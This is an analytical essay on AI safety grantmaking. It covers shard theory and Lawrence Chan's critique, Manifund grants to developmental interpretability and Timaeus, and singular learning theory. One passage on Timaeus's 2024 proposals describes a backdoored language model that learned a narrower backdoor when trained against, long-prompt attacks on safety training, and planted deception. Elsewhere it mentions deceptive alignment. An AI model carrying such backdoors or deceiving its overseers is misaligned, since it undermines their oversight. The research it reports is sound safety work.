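About a third of the entry concerns pay. Habryka started from the fund's usual 70% of an industry salary, and thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. If he applied both rules, $220,000 corresponds to an industry salary of roughly $224,000 to $262,000. He was unsure whether the fund should keep paying this much after the collapse of FTX.

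### What the proponents claimed, and what Chan doubted

Turner and Pope were confident about parts of their theory but gave no probability for the whole. In their main 2022 essay, they were "pretty confident" that the brain's reward circuitry is fairly simple and doesn't contain detailed instructions for human values. They also thought the theory neatly explained a range of familiar behaviour. For example, many people would save a child drowning in front of them but would not give the same amount of money to save one far away. Turner and Pope explain this by saying that people mostly get their rewards for helping children face to face, so the relevant shard is most active when the child is nearby.

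They were more careful about the details. They described their story about the baby as speculation and warned that they had left out hedges only to keep it short. They also said they could not have predicted how many participants in Stanley Milgram's experiments would obey an authority figure who told them to give someone electric shocks. Explaining well-known behaviour is easier than predicting a number, so the examples in the essay are fairly weak evidence.

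Lawrence Chan, who later became a guest manager at the LTFF, published an appraisal in December 2022 under the name LawrenceC. He was not a member of Team Shard. He broke shard theory down into nine claims:

1. Agents consist of shards.
2. Most shards care about things in the agent's model of the world.
3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped.
4. Reward is a poor description of what the agent pursues.
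5. Shards that plan strategically will take control from simpler ones.
6. An agent's final values depend heavily on its early experience and little on the design of its network.
7. Trainers can reliably produce the values they want by choosing when to give rewards.
8. An agent that learns a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded is not a separate problem for alignment.
9. Human values form in this way.

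The seventh claim offers a method for building a safe AI, and someone could reject it while accepting the first four. Chan called it fairly controversial, since most other approaches assume such control is impossible without strong extra assumptions, such as very good tools for reading a network's internals. The fifth claim also weakens the contrast with a single-minded agent, because a strategic shard could steer the agent away from situations that activate rival shards, until the agent mostly pursues that shard's goal.

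Chan broadly sympathised with the intuitions behind the theory, but had reservations about every claim. The most basic was that nobody had precisely defined a shard or had a procedure for finding shards in a given agent. The maze example avoids this problem because its two computations are specified in advance. In a real network, researchers would have to decide which of many overlapping computations count as a shard, and without a definition they could probably fit the theory to almost any behaviour after observing it.

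Chan also thought there was good reason to expect sophisticated agents to pursue reward. Suppose the cheese in the maze moves around during training. Going to the corner then earns a reward only some of the time, so the corner computation gains little, while the cheese computation keeps getting stronger. As training covers more tasks, other substitutes for reward fail in the same way, and a computation that tracks reward itself has an advantage. In the discussion of his appraisal, Chan considered this pursuit of reward quite likely by default but "nowhere near inevitable".

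A defender of the theory in that discussion, probably Turner, replied that training can only reinforce what an agent actually does. For example, if a glitch would give AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft, a million points of reward for making 300 precise moves, the program would almost certainly never try them, so training would never teach it to exploit the glitch. This is a good objection to assuming that trained agents maximise reward, but it is less convincing against Chan's weaker claim that broad training favours agents that care about reward to some extent.

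The same defender gave a 2–5% chance that agents end up deciding mainly on the basis of something very close to reward, but about a 60% chance that agents care at least somewhat about reward for its own sake. They also admitted they were confused about how this works in people. The two sides were therefore closer than the title of Turner's essay suggests.

Chan received money for his criticism too. Nate Soares of MIRI, who had published his own objections to one of Turner's proposals, offered him a $3,000 prize because he thought such summaries of research agendas were quite valuable. Chan's appraisal came out after the grants to Smith and Udell, but several months before the fund approved Turner's $220,000. Habryka may have shared some of Chan's doubts, but he does not discuss any of the nine claims in his write-up.

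### The steering project on Manifund

Manifund's *Activation vector steering with BCI* (brain–computer interface) is a 2023 proposal by Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple to connect steering vectors with human brain activity. They planned to scan about 25 volunteers and budgeted for 25 hours of scanner time at $660 an hour, though they hoped for more hours. They would then look for a simple mathematical mapping between the volunteers' brain states and a language model's internal activity. If they found one, developers might be able to steer a model to represent a particular person's attitudes more accurately, or train a model to judge answers more as people do.

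Thiergart connected the project to Turner's group. She had spent six months on Team Shard, mentored by Turner, and co-authored the group's work on steering the maze agent and the language model. Dalrymple had suggested the brain experiment before he saw those results, and his main research was on an unrelated approach that uses formal proofs of safety. Neither described themselves as a shard theorist in the proposal, and the project did not depend on the theory being true.

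The project did depend on a related claim about learning. When asked how it might fail, Thiergart and Dalrymple said that AIs may not make value judgements the way humans do, which would make the work a waste of time. Shard theory gives a reason to hope for some similarity, because it holds that reinforcement forms values in both people and machines. But two systems could learn similarly and still represent what they learned very differently.

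They asked for $244,000. Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, gave $15,000, and Evan Hubinger matched it. Another donation of $150 brought the total to $30,150, according to Manifund's records, about 12% of what they asked for. Hubinger did not comment on the project's page.

Abramovitch had interviewed Thiergart and was impressed by how clearly she explained the idea. He thought she was talented and wanted to help her lead projects, partly because AI safety research seemed short of people with management experience. Reviewers from the Nonlinear Network, which circulates funding applications among donors, had given "great feedback" on two projects she proposed. She was most excited about this one, and he believed people should nearly always do the project that excites them most. He also cited Dalrymple's reputation for insight and the promising early results from steering.

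His main reservation was that he knew too little about alignment or neurotechnology to tell whether the project was worth doing, and he thought few people would be qualified to judge. He also found it expensive and worried that it might distract Thiergart from her other job, although she had told him that her employer broadly supported the project. He hoped his $15,000 would encourage others to fund at least a smaller version, which the team was discussing with the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies.

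Abramovitch did not comment on whether human and machine judgements are similar enough for the experiment to work. Adrian Regenfuss came closest to discussing this in a later comment on the proposal. He liked the idea but suspected that adding vectors was too inflexible to connect human thinking with something potentially very alien, and he would have preferred a plan that also trained models on brain signals.

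When Abramovitch asked for an update in early 2024, Thiergart told him the project had not raised the minimum it needed and work had not started. The money was still in her account, and she expected to decide by the end of March whether to raise more, switch to something cheaper or return it. Abramovitch appreciated her honesty and wrote that he was still very "bullish" on her, whether she did this project or another one.

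## Why did Manifund regrantors fund the first developmental interpretability project in 2023?

Four Manifund regrantors gave $143,200 in 2023 to Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues, who wanted to find out whether developmental interpretability (DevInterp) was worth pursuing. Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland, was the main funder. Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd together gave $30,000, although Abramovitch said he could not judge the theory and Kidd felt he did not fully understand the research direction. Both wrote mostly about the researchers, and Kidd also cited Hubinger's support.

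### The free energy formula

Training a network means looking for parameter settings with a low loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts its training data. Many settings usually do about equally well, and singular learning theory (SLT) is about which of them a learner ends up with.

The learner in the theory is Bayesian. It doesn't choose one setting, but spreads its belief over all of them and gives more weight to those that predict the data well. Suppose we divide the settings into regions, each containing one kind of solution to the task. Watanabe's formula for the free energy of a region, F, is approximately:

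F ≈ nL + λ log n

- n is the number of training examples.
- L is the average loss per example at the best setting in the region.
- λ is the learning coefficient, which measures how complex the solution effectively is.
- log is the natural logarithm.

Free energy (F) is the negative logarithm of the region's total weight, so the learner gives the most weight to the region with the lowest F. The first term penalizes poor predictions and grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the second penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly.

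The complexity penalty depends on how many settings in the region are nearly as good as the best one. If a setting's loss is higher than the best setting's loss, L, by ε, its weight is e^(−nε) times the best setting's weight. Settings with an ε much larger than 1/n therefore hardly count. For small ε, the share of settings within ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε^λ, which becomes n^(−λ) when ε is 1/n. Multiplying this share by the best setting's weight, e^(−nL), gives the region's total weight, whose negative logarithm is nL + λ log n.

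If a model has one parameter w and the extra loss is w², the settings within ε of the best lie between −√ε and √ε. Their share is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the extra loss is w⁴, the loss is flatter near its minimum, so more settings are nearly as good and λ is 1/4. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. In ordinary statistical models every parameter matters and λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network many settings give the same behaviour, so λ can be much smaller.

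Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network could solve a task in two ways. The simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 10, while the complex one has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 100.

| Training examples | F, simple solution | F, complex solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 1,821 | Simple |
| 104,000 | 10,516 | 10,515 | About equal |
| 200,000 | 20,122 | 19,221 | Complex |

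The complex solution is always more accurate, but its accuracy outweighs its complexity only after about 104,000 examples. At that point the simple solution's extra loss, 0.01n, equals the complex solution's extra penalty, 90 log n.

The switch is also abrupt. At 103,000 examples the simple solution has nearly 7,000 times the weight of the complex one, but at 105,000 the complex solution has more than 12,000 times the weight of the simple one. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, so the exact odds mean little. Still, about 2% more data is enough to reverse a large difference in weight, which is a phase transition in the strict sense.

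DevInterp's proponents hoped that real networks acquire much of their internal structure in transitions like this. If so, researchers could study each structure as it appears, which might be easier than analyzing a fully trained network that contains thousands of them.

The formula alone doesn't show that real training works this way. In the theory, n is the number of examples and the learner considers every setting at once, whereas real training adjusts a single setting step by step, often going through the same examples many times. A network could stay near the simple solution long after the formula favours the complex one, or change so gradually that nobody could identify a moment of transition.

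To look for transitions in a real network, researchers need to know λ near the network's current setting. This is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The usual way to estimate it is to sample nearby settings, favouring those with low loss, and see how much worse they are on average:

LLC ≈ (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the current setting)

With 100,000 examples, n / log n is about 8,700, so if the average loss nearby is 0.0115 higher than the current loss, the LLC is about 100. In the invented example, the loss falls from 0.10 to 0.09 during training while the LLC rises from 10 to 100.

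### The July 2023 proposal

The team was Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Stan van Wingerden and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who had first proposed DevInterp. They had recently run a summit on SLT and alignment for about 40 people in person and 140 online. They asked on Manifund for money for the first phase of a longer plan and said they had not yet secured other funding.

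They planned to begin with two cases. One was a set of small artificial networks that store more features than they have dimensions, on which they had already presented preliminary work. The other was induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. They would then take a variety of models in which researchers had already found circuits (groups of connected parts that do an identifiable job), and for each one:

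1. Look for phase transitions, using the loss, the learning coefficient and another SLT quantity called the singular fluctuation.
2. Sort the network's weights at each transition into control and state variables. These terms come from physics. When someone heats water until it boils, the temperature is a control variable, which rises gradually, and the density is a state variable, which drops suddenly.
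3. Examine the network's circuits at the transition.
4. Compare them with the circuits that others had found at the end of training.

The last step would show whether studying a network during training reveals the same structures as analyzing it afterwards. If so, researchers would have some reason to trust the method on networks whose circuits nobody had found.

The team expected to have enough evidence in six months to "confirm that DevInterp is a viable research program". They expected the work to produce concrete new alignment techniques within two years. If the project succeeded, they expected DevInterp to become a major part of technical alignment work within a few years.

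These forecasts don't fit well with the project's stated purpose of assessing whether DevInterp was viable. Elsewhere in the proposal the team was more open-minded. They planned to look for signs of the presence or absence of phase transitions, and thought they should know by the end whether the programme "has legs". But they gave no probabilities, and did not describe a result that would make them abandon the programme. Timaeus, the organisation they founded, applied for more money in 2024. Its application, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, described the original aim as to "establish the viability" of DevInterp, which is closer to confirming viability than assessing it.

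Researchers can run a fair test of something they expect to work, and people who doubted DevInterp would be unlikely to have spent years preparing for it. The choice of test cases is a bigger problem than the researchers' expectations. Induction heads were already well known for forming abruptly, and the team had already found promising results in the small networks. Success in these cases would show that the methods can detect a transition where there is one, but it would provide little evidence about how many of the important structures in a large network form through such transitions.

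In its October launch announcement, Timaeus said the strongest critique it knew was that nobody yet knew how common phase transitions are in training, or whether they make a good target for alignment. It called DevInterp a good investment if many important structures form in phase transitions, and made finding out whether they do one of its top priorities.

It also warned that simple measurements might miss transitions that exist. This may well be true, but it makes the programme harder to refute, because a failed search could mean that the measurements were too crude. The team responded by starting with smaller systems in which they could definitely show that transitions occur. That is a sensible way to develop a method, though it postpones the question about large networks.

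The team also wrote in the proposal that better knowledge of how networks learn could help companies build more powerful AI sooner. They thought this risk was quite low for the next year but were less sure about the longer term, and they proposed a fellowship to assess it in confidence. They declined to say publicly how they thought this could happen. Neither Abramovitch nor Kidd mentioned this risk when explaining his grant, although Kidd often raises it for other projects.

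### Who gave first

Rachel Weinberg, a programmer at Manifund, seems to have made the first offer, and Hubinger the first large grant. Weinberg had a $50,000 regranting budget, mainly so that Manifund's staff could test their own site. She was excited about the proposal and considered a dominance assurance contract, in which an organiser promises to pay backers a bonus if a project misses its target. She instead offered 10% matching, a simpler way to encourage other regrantors to give, and Hubinger accepted.

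The matching offer was a reasonable way to deal with what Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calls "funder chicken", where each funder waits for someone else to pay. Matching gives the next funder a reason to act immediately, and the offer costs nothing if nobody takes it up.

In another 2026 post, Manifund gave a different order of events, writing that Hubinger funded the project and that Weinberg and Kidd then added money because of his funding and endorsement. In both accounts Weinberg's money followed Hubinger's, since she had nothing to match until he gave, but the accounts differ on why she contributed. The account with the matching offer is probably more accurate, because it is more specific and dates from August 2023, soon after the events. Hubinger's endorsement may have reassured Weinberg, but she was already interested.

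Abramovitch gave next, contributing $10,000 after his budget was topped up that August, according to the transactions on his Manifund profile. Kidd had just become a regrantor, and this was his first grant. Kidd's comment mentions Hubinger's recent regrant, the launch of Timaeus and a conference where he had met Murfet, so he probably gave in September or October. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) is therefore slightly wrong to date all of the money to August.

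The different dates also explain most of the differences between the published totals:

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $112,000 | The project's funding in August 2023, before Abramovitch and Kidd gave |
| $142,000 | Timaeus' figure in October, which matches the first total plus their $30,000 |
| $143,200 | Manifund's later figure for all four regrantors |
| About $144,700 | What remains of the $599,700 the team raised in 2023, after subtracting $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) |

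The last two totals differ by about $1,500, which presumably came from small donors. Subtracting Abramovitch and Kidd's $30,000 from the $143,200 leaves $113,200 from Hubinger and Weinberg. At exactly 10% matching, about $103,000 of that would have come from Hubinger and $10,000 from Weinberg.

### What Hubinger knew about Hoogland

Hubinger and Weinberg both published reasons for their grants, which Manifund later called helpful evidence for larger funders. Manifund's own explanation of Hubinger's grant is mainly about his relationship with Hoogland. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland in the winter of 2022–23 at MATS, the training programme where Team Shard had formed. In the review *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025), a new member of Manifund's staff, calls this the "sweet spot for regranting". A donor who knows from public information that Hubinger is an expert can give him a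 budget and also benefit from what he has learned privately about people like Hoogland.

This is a good argument, particularly for a project with few results to judge. A mentor sees how a researcher responds when an experiment fails or someone finds a flaw in their reasoning, which a funder can rarely learn from a proposal. But in a few months of mentoring, Hubinger would learn much more about Hoogland than about whether phase transitions are common in large networks.

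Mentors may also overrate their former students, or want them to do well. Hubinger had stayed out of the LTFF's vote on Adam Shimi for this reason, but there was no vote on Manifund. By October he was also one of Timaeus' two advisers, along with David Dalrymple, whose brain-scanning project Hubinger had supported that summer. None of this was secret, and Manifund presents the mentoring as a strength of the grant.

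Hubinger's comments on another Manifund project help explain why mentoring mattered to him. When he supported a researcher called Lawrence, he wrote that he was normally "somewhat skeptical of totally independent alignment work". He thought such work did not have a fantastic record without a mentor, and that this grant might do little more than keep Lawrence learning and working. He recommended it anyway because of Lawrence's record, his exciting ideas and a recommendation from someone Hubinger trusted.

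He did not raise these doubts in 2021 when he argued for giving John Wentworth something like tenure, although Wentworth also worked independently. The two positions are compatible, since he was willing to make exceptions for people with a strong record, and Wentworth's record was much longer than Hoogland's.

Hubinger's doubts about independent work were a weaker objection to the DevInterp project than to many others on Manifund. The team was far less isolated than the researchers he had in mind. It had four members, including a professor with dozens of publications, and Hubinger was available to advise them.

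### Abramovitch's and Kidd's reasons

Abramovitch, who ran a cryptocurrency fund and had been a chemistry PhD student, said in his comment on the grant that he saw merit in trying a range of approaches to interpretability. He thought that if SLT turned out to be sound, a lot of knowledge from physics and chemistry would apply directly. The free energy formula gives this idea some support, because physicists and chemists have long used a similar trade-off to work out when a substance will change phase. But his first reservation was that he did not know about the merits of SLT and was "not equipped to judge".

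He also thought the researchers were very good value and was excited about bringing Murfet into the field. He praised Hoogland's ability to explain his reasoning, called van Wingerden very smart, and hoped the project would lead to a new company or charity. His second reservation was that the team did not seem to have thought through what they would do if they succeeded.

This was how Abramovitch generally made grants. On his profile he says that very smart people with the right values and incentives are a better bet than a good starting idea, and that he considers himself a very good judge of people. If he knows someone well enough, he is willing to fund them even if he can't properly assess their research. He had made a similar bet on Lisa Thiergart's brain-scanning project, which never started.

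The size of his grant is a poor measure of how much he liked the project, because he was saving money for two other grants and wanted to help the team get past $125,000. He also disclosed that he might want to hire van Wingerden as a consultant, and said that funding the project probably made this less likely. When he learned that the SFF had given the team about $500,000, he ruled out further Manifund grants for the time being.

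Kidd had a physics PhD and co-directed MATS, so he was better placed to judge the research. In his comment, he called DevInterp a potentially promising and relatively underexplored way to study how networks generalise, meaning how they behave on inputs they had not seen in training. He hoped it would complement other kinds of interpretability and eventually help researchers predict and steer dangerous capabilities. One of his examples was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training because it is pursuing some other goal.

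Kidd said more about the research than Abramovitch did, but neither claimed to have checked the theory. Kidd had read several of Hoogland's and Murfet's posts and watched several of their talks, but still felt he did not "entirely grasp the research direction". He could have spent longer on it, but he was already more than confident enough to recommend $20,000.

Kidd was much more definite about the people. He had seen Hoogland at MATS and thought that Hoogland's research was impressive and that Hoogland responded well to criticism. He cited endorsements from Murfet, Hubinger and David Krueger, and took Hubinger's recent grant as a sign that Hubinger still believed in the work. Kidd's support is therefore not fully independent of Hubinger's. Both men also knew Hoogland through MATS, which Kidd disclosed but did not consider a conflict of interest.

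Some of Kidd's reasons would apply even if SLT proved useless for alignment. He knew many former physicists and mathematicians who cared about AI safety but had no obvious way to use their skills, and he thought DevInterp could provide one. Murfet also wanted to build Australia's first dedicated academic AI safety lab. Kidd had studied in Queensland and thought Australia produced good researchers but had nowhere to employ them. He had reservations about Hoogland's youth, Murfet's inexperience in AI safety, and whether the University of Melbourne would support the team.

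Kidd also had to decide quickly, because Hoogland and Murfet told him that they needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant, and larger funders seemed slower or more reluctant. Hoogland estimated that one paper would take about a year of an assistant's time and cost $40,000. Kidd gave $20,000, which was 40% of his budget at the time, even though he only partly understood the research. This covered half a paper, and he invited another regrantor to fund the other half. At $40,000 per paper, the four regrantors' money would cover between three and four papers.

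Some people with more relevant expertise supported the agenda. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, another version of the same review, Richardson (2025) names Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, who both work on mathematical theories of alignment. He said he was not well placed to form an inside view, and thought it made sense to take their judgement into account. He described the agenda as partly "big if true", meaning that the strong version might be unlikely but could lead to meaningful progress if it were right. This case for the project is much more cautious than the team's own forecasts, but it is still a reasonable one for funding six months of experiments.

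Kidd made a fuller case for this type of bet in 2024, when he gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, an organisation that helps academics from other fields move into AI safety. He wrote that some of the basic research it supported had a low chance of paying off but might be critical in worst-case scenarios. These included a future in which early AI systems can't be used to help solve alignment and, less likely in his view, one in which AI starts improving itself very rapidly.

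He did not want every funder to follow this strategy. He preferred the mix at MATS, where about half the technical research was basic and half applied. But AI companies and MATS were already doing a lot of applied work, so he thought it made sense for PIBBSS to look for ideas that others neglected. He warned it against moving towards mainstream interpretability and encouraged it to "embrace the weird". He showed the same preference in 2023 when he described DevInterp as underexplored.

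Kidd also admitted in the PIBBSS note that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts. He had done much the same with DevInterp, where the expert he knew best was Hubinger. He explained in the note why he was willing to fund long shots, but he never said how likely he thought DevInterp was to succeed, so it's unclear whether he considered it one.

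## Why did Adam Gleave support Timaeus in 2024 while doubting its theory?

Adam Gleave supported Timaeus because he thought it had a strong team, had influenced other researchers, and would change direction if its theory failed. He did not claim to know whether that theory, singular learning theory (SLT), would work. He was sceptical partly because of the neural tangent kernel, an earlier theory of how networks learn that he considered elegant but not very explanatory. The comparison only partly fits, because SLT avoids the older theory's main simplification but has a large gap of its own.

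### The request for $670,000

Timaeus, which grew out of the 2023 project, went back to Manifund in mid-2024 and asked for $670,000 to spend over eight months, including $500,000 for staff and $55,000 for computing. It had raised $800,000 since October 2023 from Manifund, the SFF, the LTFF and another AI safety fund, enough to last until the end of the year. It received $80,680, about 12% of its request.

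The work depended on the local learning coefficient (LLC), SLT's measure of a network's effective complexity near its current setting, and on two restricted versions of it. For one version, researchers freeze all of the network's weights except those in one part and measure how the loss responds to changes there. For the other, they measure the loss only on a certain kind of data, such as computer code. Timaeus proposed four projects:

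- Evan Hubinger and colleagues had trained a hidden harmful behaviour, or backdoor, into a language model. When they tried to train it away, the model learned a more specific backdoor instead. They suspected that training favours simpler modifications, and Timaeus wanted to use SLT to investigate this.
- A model with a backdoor may compute differently on slightly different kinds of input. The team would test whether the LLC could reveal this.
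- People can sometimes get round a model's safety training by filling a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour. The team would study how the model's way of computing changes over such a prompt.
- The team would build a small safety test that examines a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, and try it on models with deliberately planted deception or backdoors.

Timaeus wrote that the 2023 project had shown that developmental interpretability (DevInterp) was viable. It said its tools had detected phase transitions in simple models and hidden stages of development in larger ones. But it also said that larger models do not go through the sharp transitions the team had set out to study in 2023. Earlier in 2024, Timaeus had explained that the changes it found in language models were consistent with SLT's phase transitions but did not necessarily happen fast, as measured in training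 steps. It had therefore started calling them "developmental stages", a term from biology.

Gradual stages may still be worth studying, but they are harder to tell apart, and finding them supports the original idea less than finding sharp transitions would have. The team was nevertheless "now confident" that the agenda was viable, and expected LLC estimation to become widely used in AI safety, but gave no probability for either.

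Timaeus also thought the LLC was ready for models with billions of parameters, although it had little experience with models above a few million. It saw no fundamental obstacle to using it on models ten times larger than those it had tried. But one of its planned studies of safety training, with the Gradient Institute in Australia, involved models of about 7 billion parameters, roughly 44 times the size of GPT-2 Small, the 160-million-parameter model on which the team had some preliminary results.

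Daniel Murfet was more cautious in a podcast interview that May (Filan, 2024, *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*). He said LLC estimates were fairly accurate in deep linear networks (simplified networks that only multiply their inputs by matrices) with up to 100 million parameters, for which mathematicians can calculate the true value. For language models, he had "basically no idea" whether the estimates were accurate, though he trusted changes in them more than the absolute values, which he thought were probably wrong. He said it was still unclear whether phase transitions matter in very large models. Other researchers could therefore adopt the LLC widely without anyone having shown that SLT describes those models.

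### What Gleave wrote

Gleave was well qualified to assess an AI safety organisation. According to his Manifund profile, he ran FAR AI, a non-profit that develops new alignment research agendas, and had a PhD in AI from Berkeley. He had also been an LTFF manager from 2020 to 2022. He was interested in SLT despite his doubts. Early in Manifund's regranting programme, he had funded Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, who later joined Timaeus, to produce introductory materials on the theory.

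Gleave began his comment on the 2024 proposal with how well Timaeus had carried out its plans. He wrote that it had quickly put together a strong team that worked well together and had produced a lot of research and outreach. This is good evidence that the organisation could finish what it started, but a productive team can also write many papers on a theory that doesn't apply to real networks.

Gleave also gave Timaeus some credit for popularizing the study of how networks change during training. He cited EleutherAI, another AI research group, whose interpretability team had begun its own work of this kind. This reason doesn't depend on SLT, because researchers can compare copies of a network saved during training without using the free energy formula.

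He then said he had not had time to evaluate the research in depth and "would not want people to defer to me on this point". He didn't understand SLT well enough to judge whether the approach was tractable, so his support was not another expert endorsement of the theory. The warning was useful because regrantors on Manifund sometimes relied on each other's judgement, as Ryan Kidd had relied on Hubinger's.

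Gleave knew little about SLT but was skeptical of it, because he had seen several attractive theoretical approximations turn out to have little explanatory power. He wanted stronger evidence before accepting another. But he expected that if SLT proved a dead end, Timaeus would eventually recognise this and move to something else valuable. He didn't say how likely he thought a dead end was, or how much money the project should get.

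Gleave disclosed two conflicts of interest, which he considered small. He informally advised the team, meeting members about once a month, but had no authority over anyone there. Jesse Hoogland also worked from FAR AI's shared office, so FAR AI might earn a little if Timaeus hired more people nearby. The advising probably matters more, because it gave Gleave a reason to want the team to do well. He could also have learned from it whether the team's members change their minds, which his prediction depended on.

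Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, approved the grant. He wrote that Timaeus had been one of the projects Manifund's regrantors were most excited about the year before. He added that Manifund generally allows regrantors to have conflicts of interest if they disclose them, and that it would very likely support a grant from Gleave to FAR AI itself if Gleave thought the project important.

Under this rule, Manifund can use the knowledge of people who work closely with a project, but readers have to decide how much to discount their praise. Chen's approval adds little independent evidence about SLT, because the excitement he mentioned came largely from regrantors who had judged the people or trusted Hubinger.

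### Why the neural tangent kernel misses features

Gleave's example of an attractive approximation was the neural tangent kernel. It comes from approximating a network near its starting parameters, θ₀. For an input x, the output after training has moved the parameters to θ is approximately:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient, ∇f(x; θ₀), is a list of how strongly each parameter affects the output for input x. The approximation multiplies each entry by how far that parameter has moved and adds up the results. The output is now linear in the parameters, though it can still depend on x in a complicated way. Training therefore becomes ordinary linear regression on features fixed before it began.

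The kernel is the product of two such lists:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel determines how much the output for x changes when a training step corrects an error on x′. In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that as the hidden layers of a simple fully connected network become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed value and stays there throughout training. *Tensor Programs II* (2020) describes a general way to compute the infinite-width kernel for other designs.

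A small example shows why width matters. Suppose a network has m hidden neurons, and its output for one input is (1/√m)(u₁v₁ + … + uₘvₘ). Each u is a neuron's incoming weight, each v is its outgoing weight, and all the weights start at random values of typical size 1. To raise the output by 1 in the most direct way, training has to move a typical weight by about 1/(2√m), which is 0.05 with 100 neurons and 0.005 with 10,000. The approximation leaves out the product of the two changes within each neuron. The total contribution of these products to the output shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so the approximation is exact with infinitely many neurons.

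Jacot and colleagues noted that individual neurons change less as the layers widen, although together their changes still have a significant effect. A network in this limit can fit its training data by combining its neurons' initial responses differently, but each neuron changes too little to become a detector for something new, such as wheels or repeated text. Hardly any internal structure would form, so DevInterp would have little to study.

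Smaller networks can behave very differently. For example, a single neuron might output uv, with both weights starting at 0.1 and a target output of 1. Its kernel is u² + v², which grows from 0.02 to 2 as both weights rise to 1. If an approximation holds the kernel at 0.02, its estimate of the time the output takes to reach 0.5 is about 15 times too long.

Gleave's description of the theory is a little harsh. Murfet told Filan that studying the infinite-width limit had helped people choose practical settings such as learning rates, and called this probably the main success of deep learning theory. But he also doubted that the neural tangent kernel described learning after the early part of training, so he and Gleave mostly agreed about its limits.

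### Does SLT have the same problem?

SLT doesn't replace the network with a linear approximation. In a linearised network trained on squared errors, the loss has the same shape around every solution, so every solution has the same learning coefficient, λ. The free energy formula then involves no trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

SLT compares solutions that differ in λ, so it can describe a network switching from one kind of solution to another. The specific reason the neural tangent kernel explains so little about features therefore doesn't apply to SLT. Gleave's broader point could still be right, because SLT makes different simplifications. It doesn't require networks to be infinitely wide, as the neural tangent kernel does, but its results are about a Bayesian learner and a very large amount of data. The neural tangent kernel deals with gradient descent, the method people use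 to train networks.

Murfet told Filan that there was no rigorous justification for applying predictions about Bayesian learning to gradient descent. The predictions did seem to match gradient descent in the small artificial networks his group had studied, and the group had also found four or five stages of training in a language model with 3 million parameters. These results are encouraging, but the stages could exist for reasons unrelated to Bayesian learning. As Murfet said, people had studied development in stages without using SLT.

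The starting weights are another problem. Filan pointed out that their spread can determine whether a network learns new features or behaves as the neural tangent kernel predicts. The two main terms of the free energy formula, nL and λ log n, don't include the starting weights. Murfet said he had not thought about this before, but guessed that they would affect a smaller constant term, which had been large enough to matter in his group's experiments. If he is right, SLT can accommodate the effect, but researchers can't safely use the simple formula without checking the terms it leaves out.

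There is also disagreement about how much data the theory needs. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay on its limits, accepts that the theory's predictions become exact with enough data, but warns that the errors at realistic amounts of data could be enormous in networks with many parameters. Murfet thought this was a question for experiments, and said the formula had worked surprisingly well in small networks with relatively little data.

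Timaeus could still use the LLC if the Bayesian theory turned out to describe training badly, because the LLC also measures how much the loss rises when researchers disturb a network's weights. That measurement is meaningful however the network was trained. Murfet expected this justification to become more important if the measurements kept matching structures that researchers had found in other ways. This is a good reason to fund the measurements, but it doesn't resolve Gleave's doubts about the theory's explanatory power.

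### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Joar Skalse, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, made a more specific objection in late 2023, after attending a workshop on the theory that summer. He argued that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise so well. A network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, will usually recognise new digits. Skalse would expect a polynomial with as many parameters, fitted to as many points, to predict new points very badly. (One commenter replied that some very large polynomial models do better than this.)

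Proponents had suggested that networks generalise because Bayesian learning favours solutions with a low λ, which are simple. Skalse replied that a low λ need not mean a simple function, since that depends on how the model's parameters map to the functions they produce.

We can see this in a model with one parameter, b, that predicts y = (1 − b³)x⁴. When b is 0, the model gives the curve y = x⁴. If that curve is the correct answer, small changes in b add loss proportional to b⁶, so λ is 1/6. When b is 1, the model gives a flat line at zero. If that line is the correct answer, small changes in b add loss roughly proportional to (b − 1)², so λ is 1/2. The curve has the lower λ, although most people would call the flat line simpler.

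Skalse used a more complicated polynomial model. In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet wasn't sure that this model behaved as Skalse claimed, but agreed that someone could build one that did. Murfet said SLT came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than it needs can generalise at all, but did not yet explain why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Skalse replied that this gap was exactly his criticism.

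Murfet also accepted that some popular explanations had misled people. One of these was Liam Carroll's post "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor", probably part of the work the LTFF had funded. Carroll said he chose the title to attract attention when almost nobody had heard of the theory. He thought Skalse was objecting to how people like Carroll interpreted SLT, since Sumio Watanabe's mathematics was sound. Skalse agreed that the theorems were true and important as mathematics, but doubted how much they revealed about deep learning.

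Other replies defended the theory more directly. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's claim that SLT ignores the connection between parameters and functions, because that connection helps determine λ. He also pointed out that the theory does include a result about generalisation, which is that a Bayesian learner's prediction error approaches λ/n as the number of examples n grows. His correction is fair, but someone still has to show why λ is low for real networks on real data.

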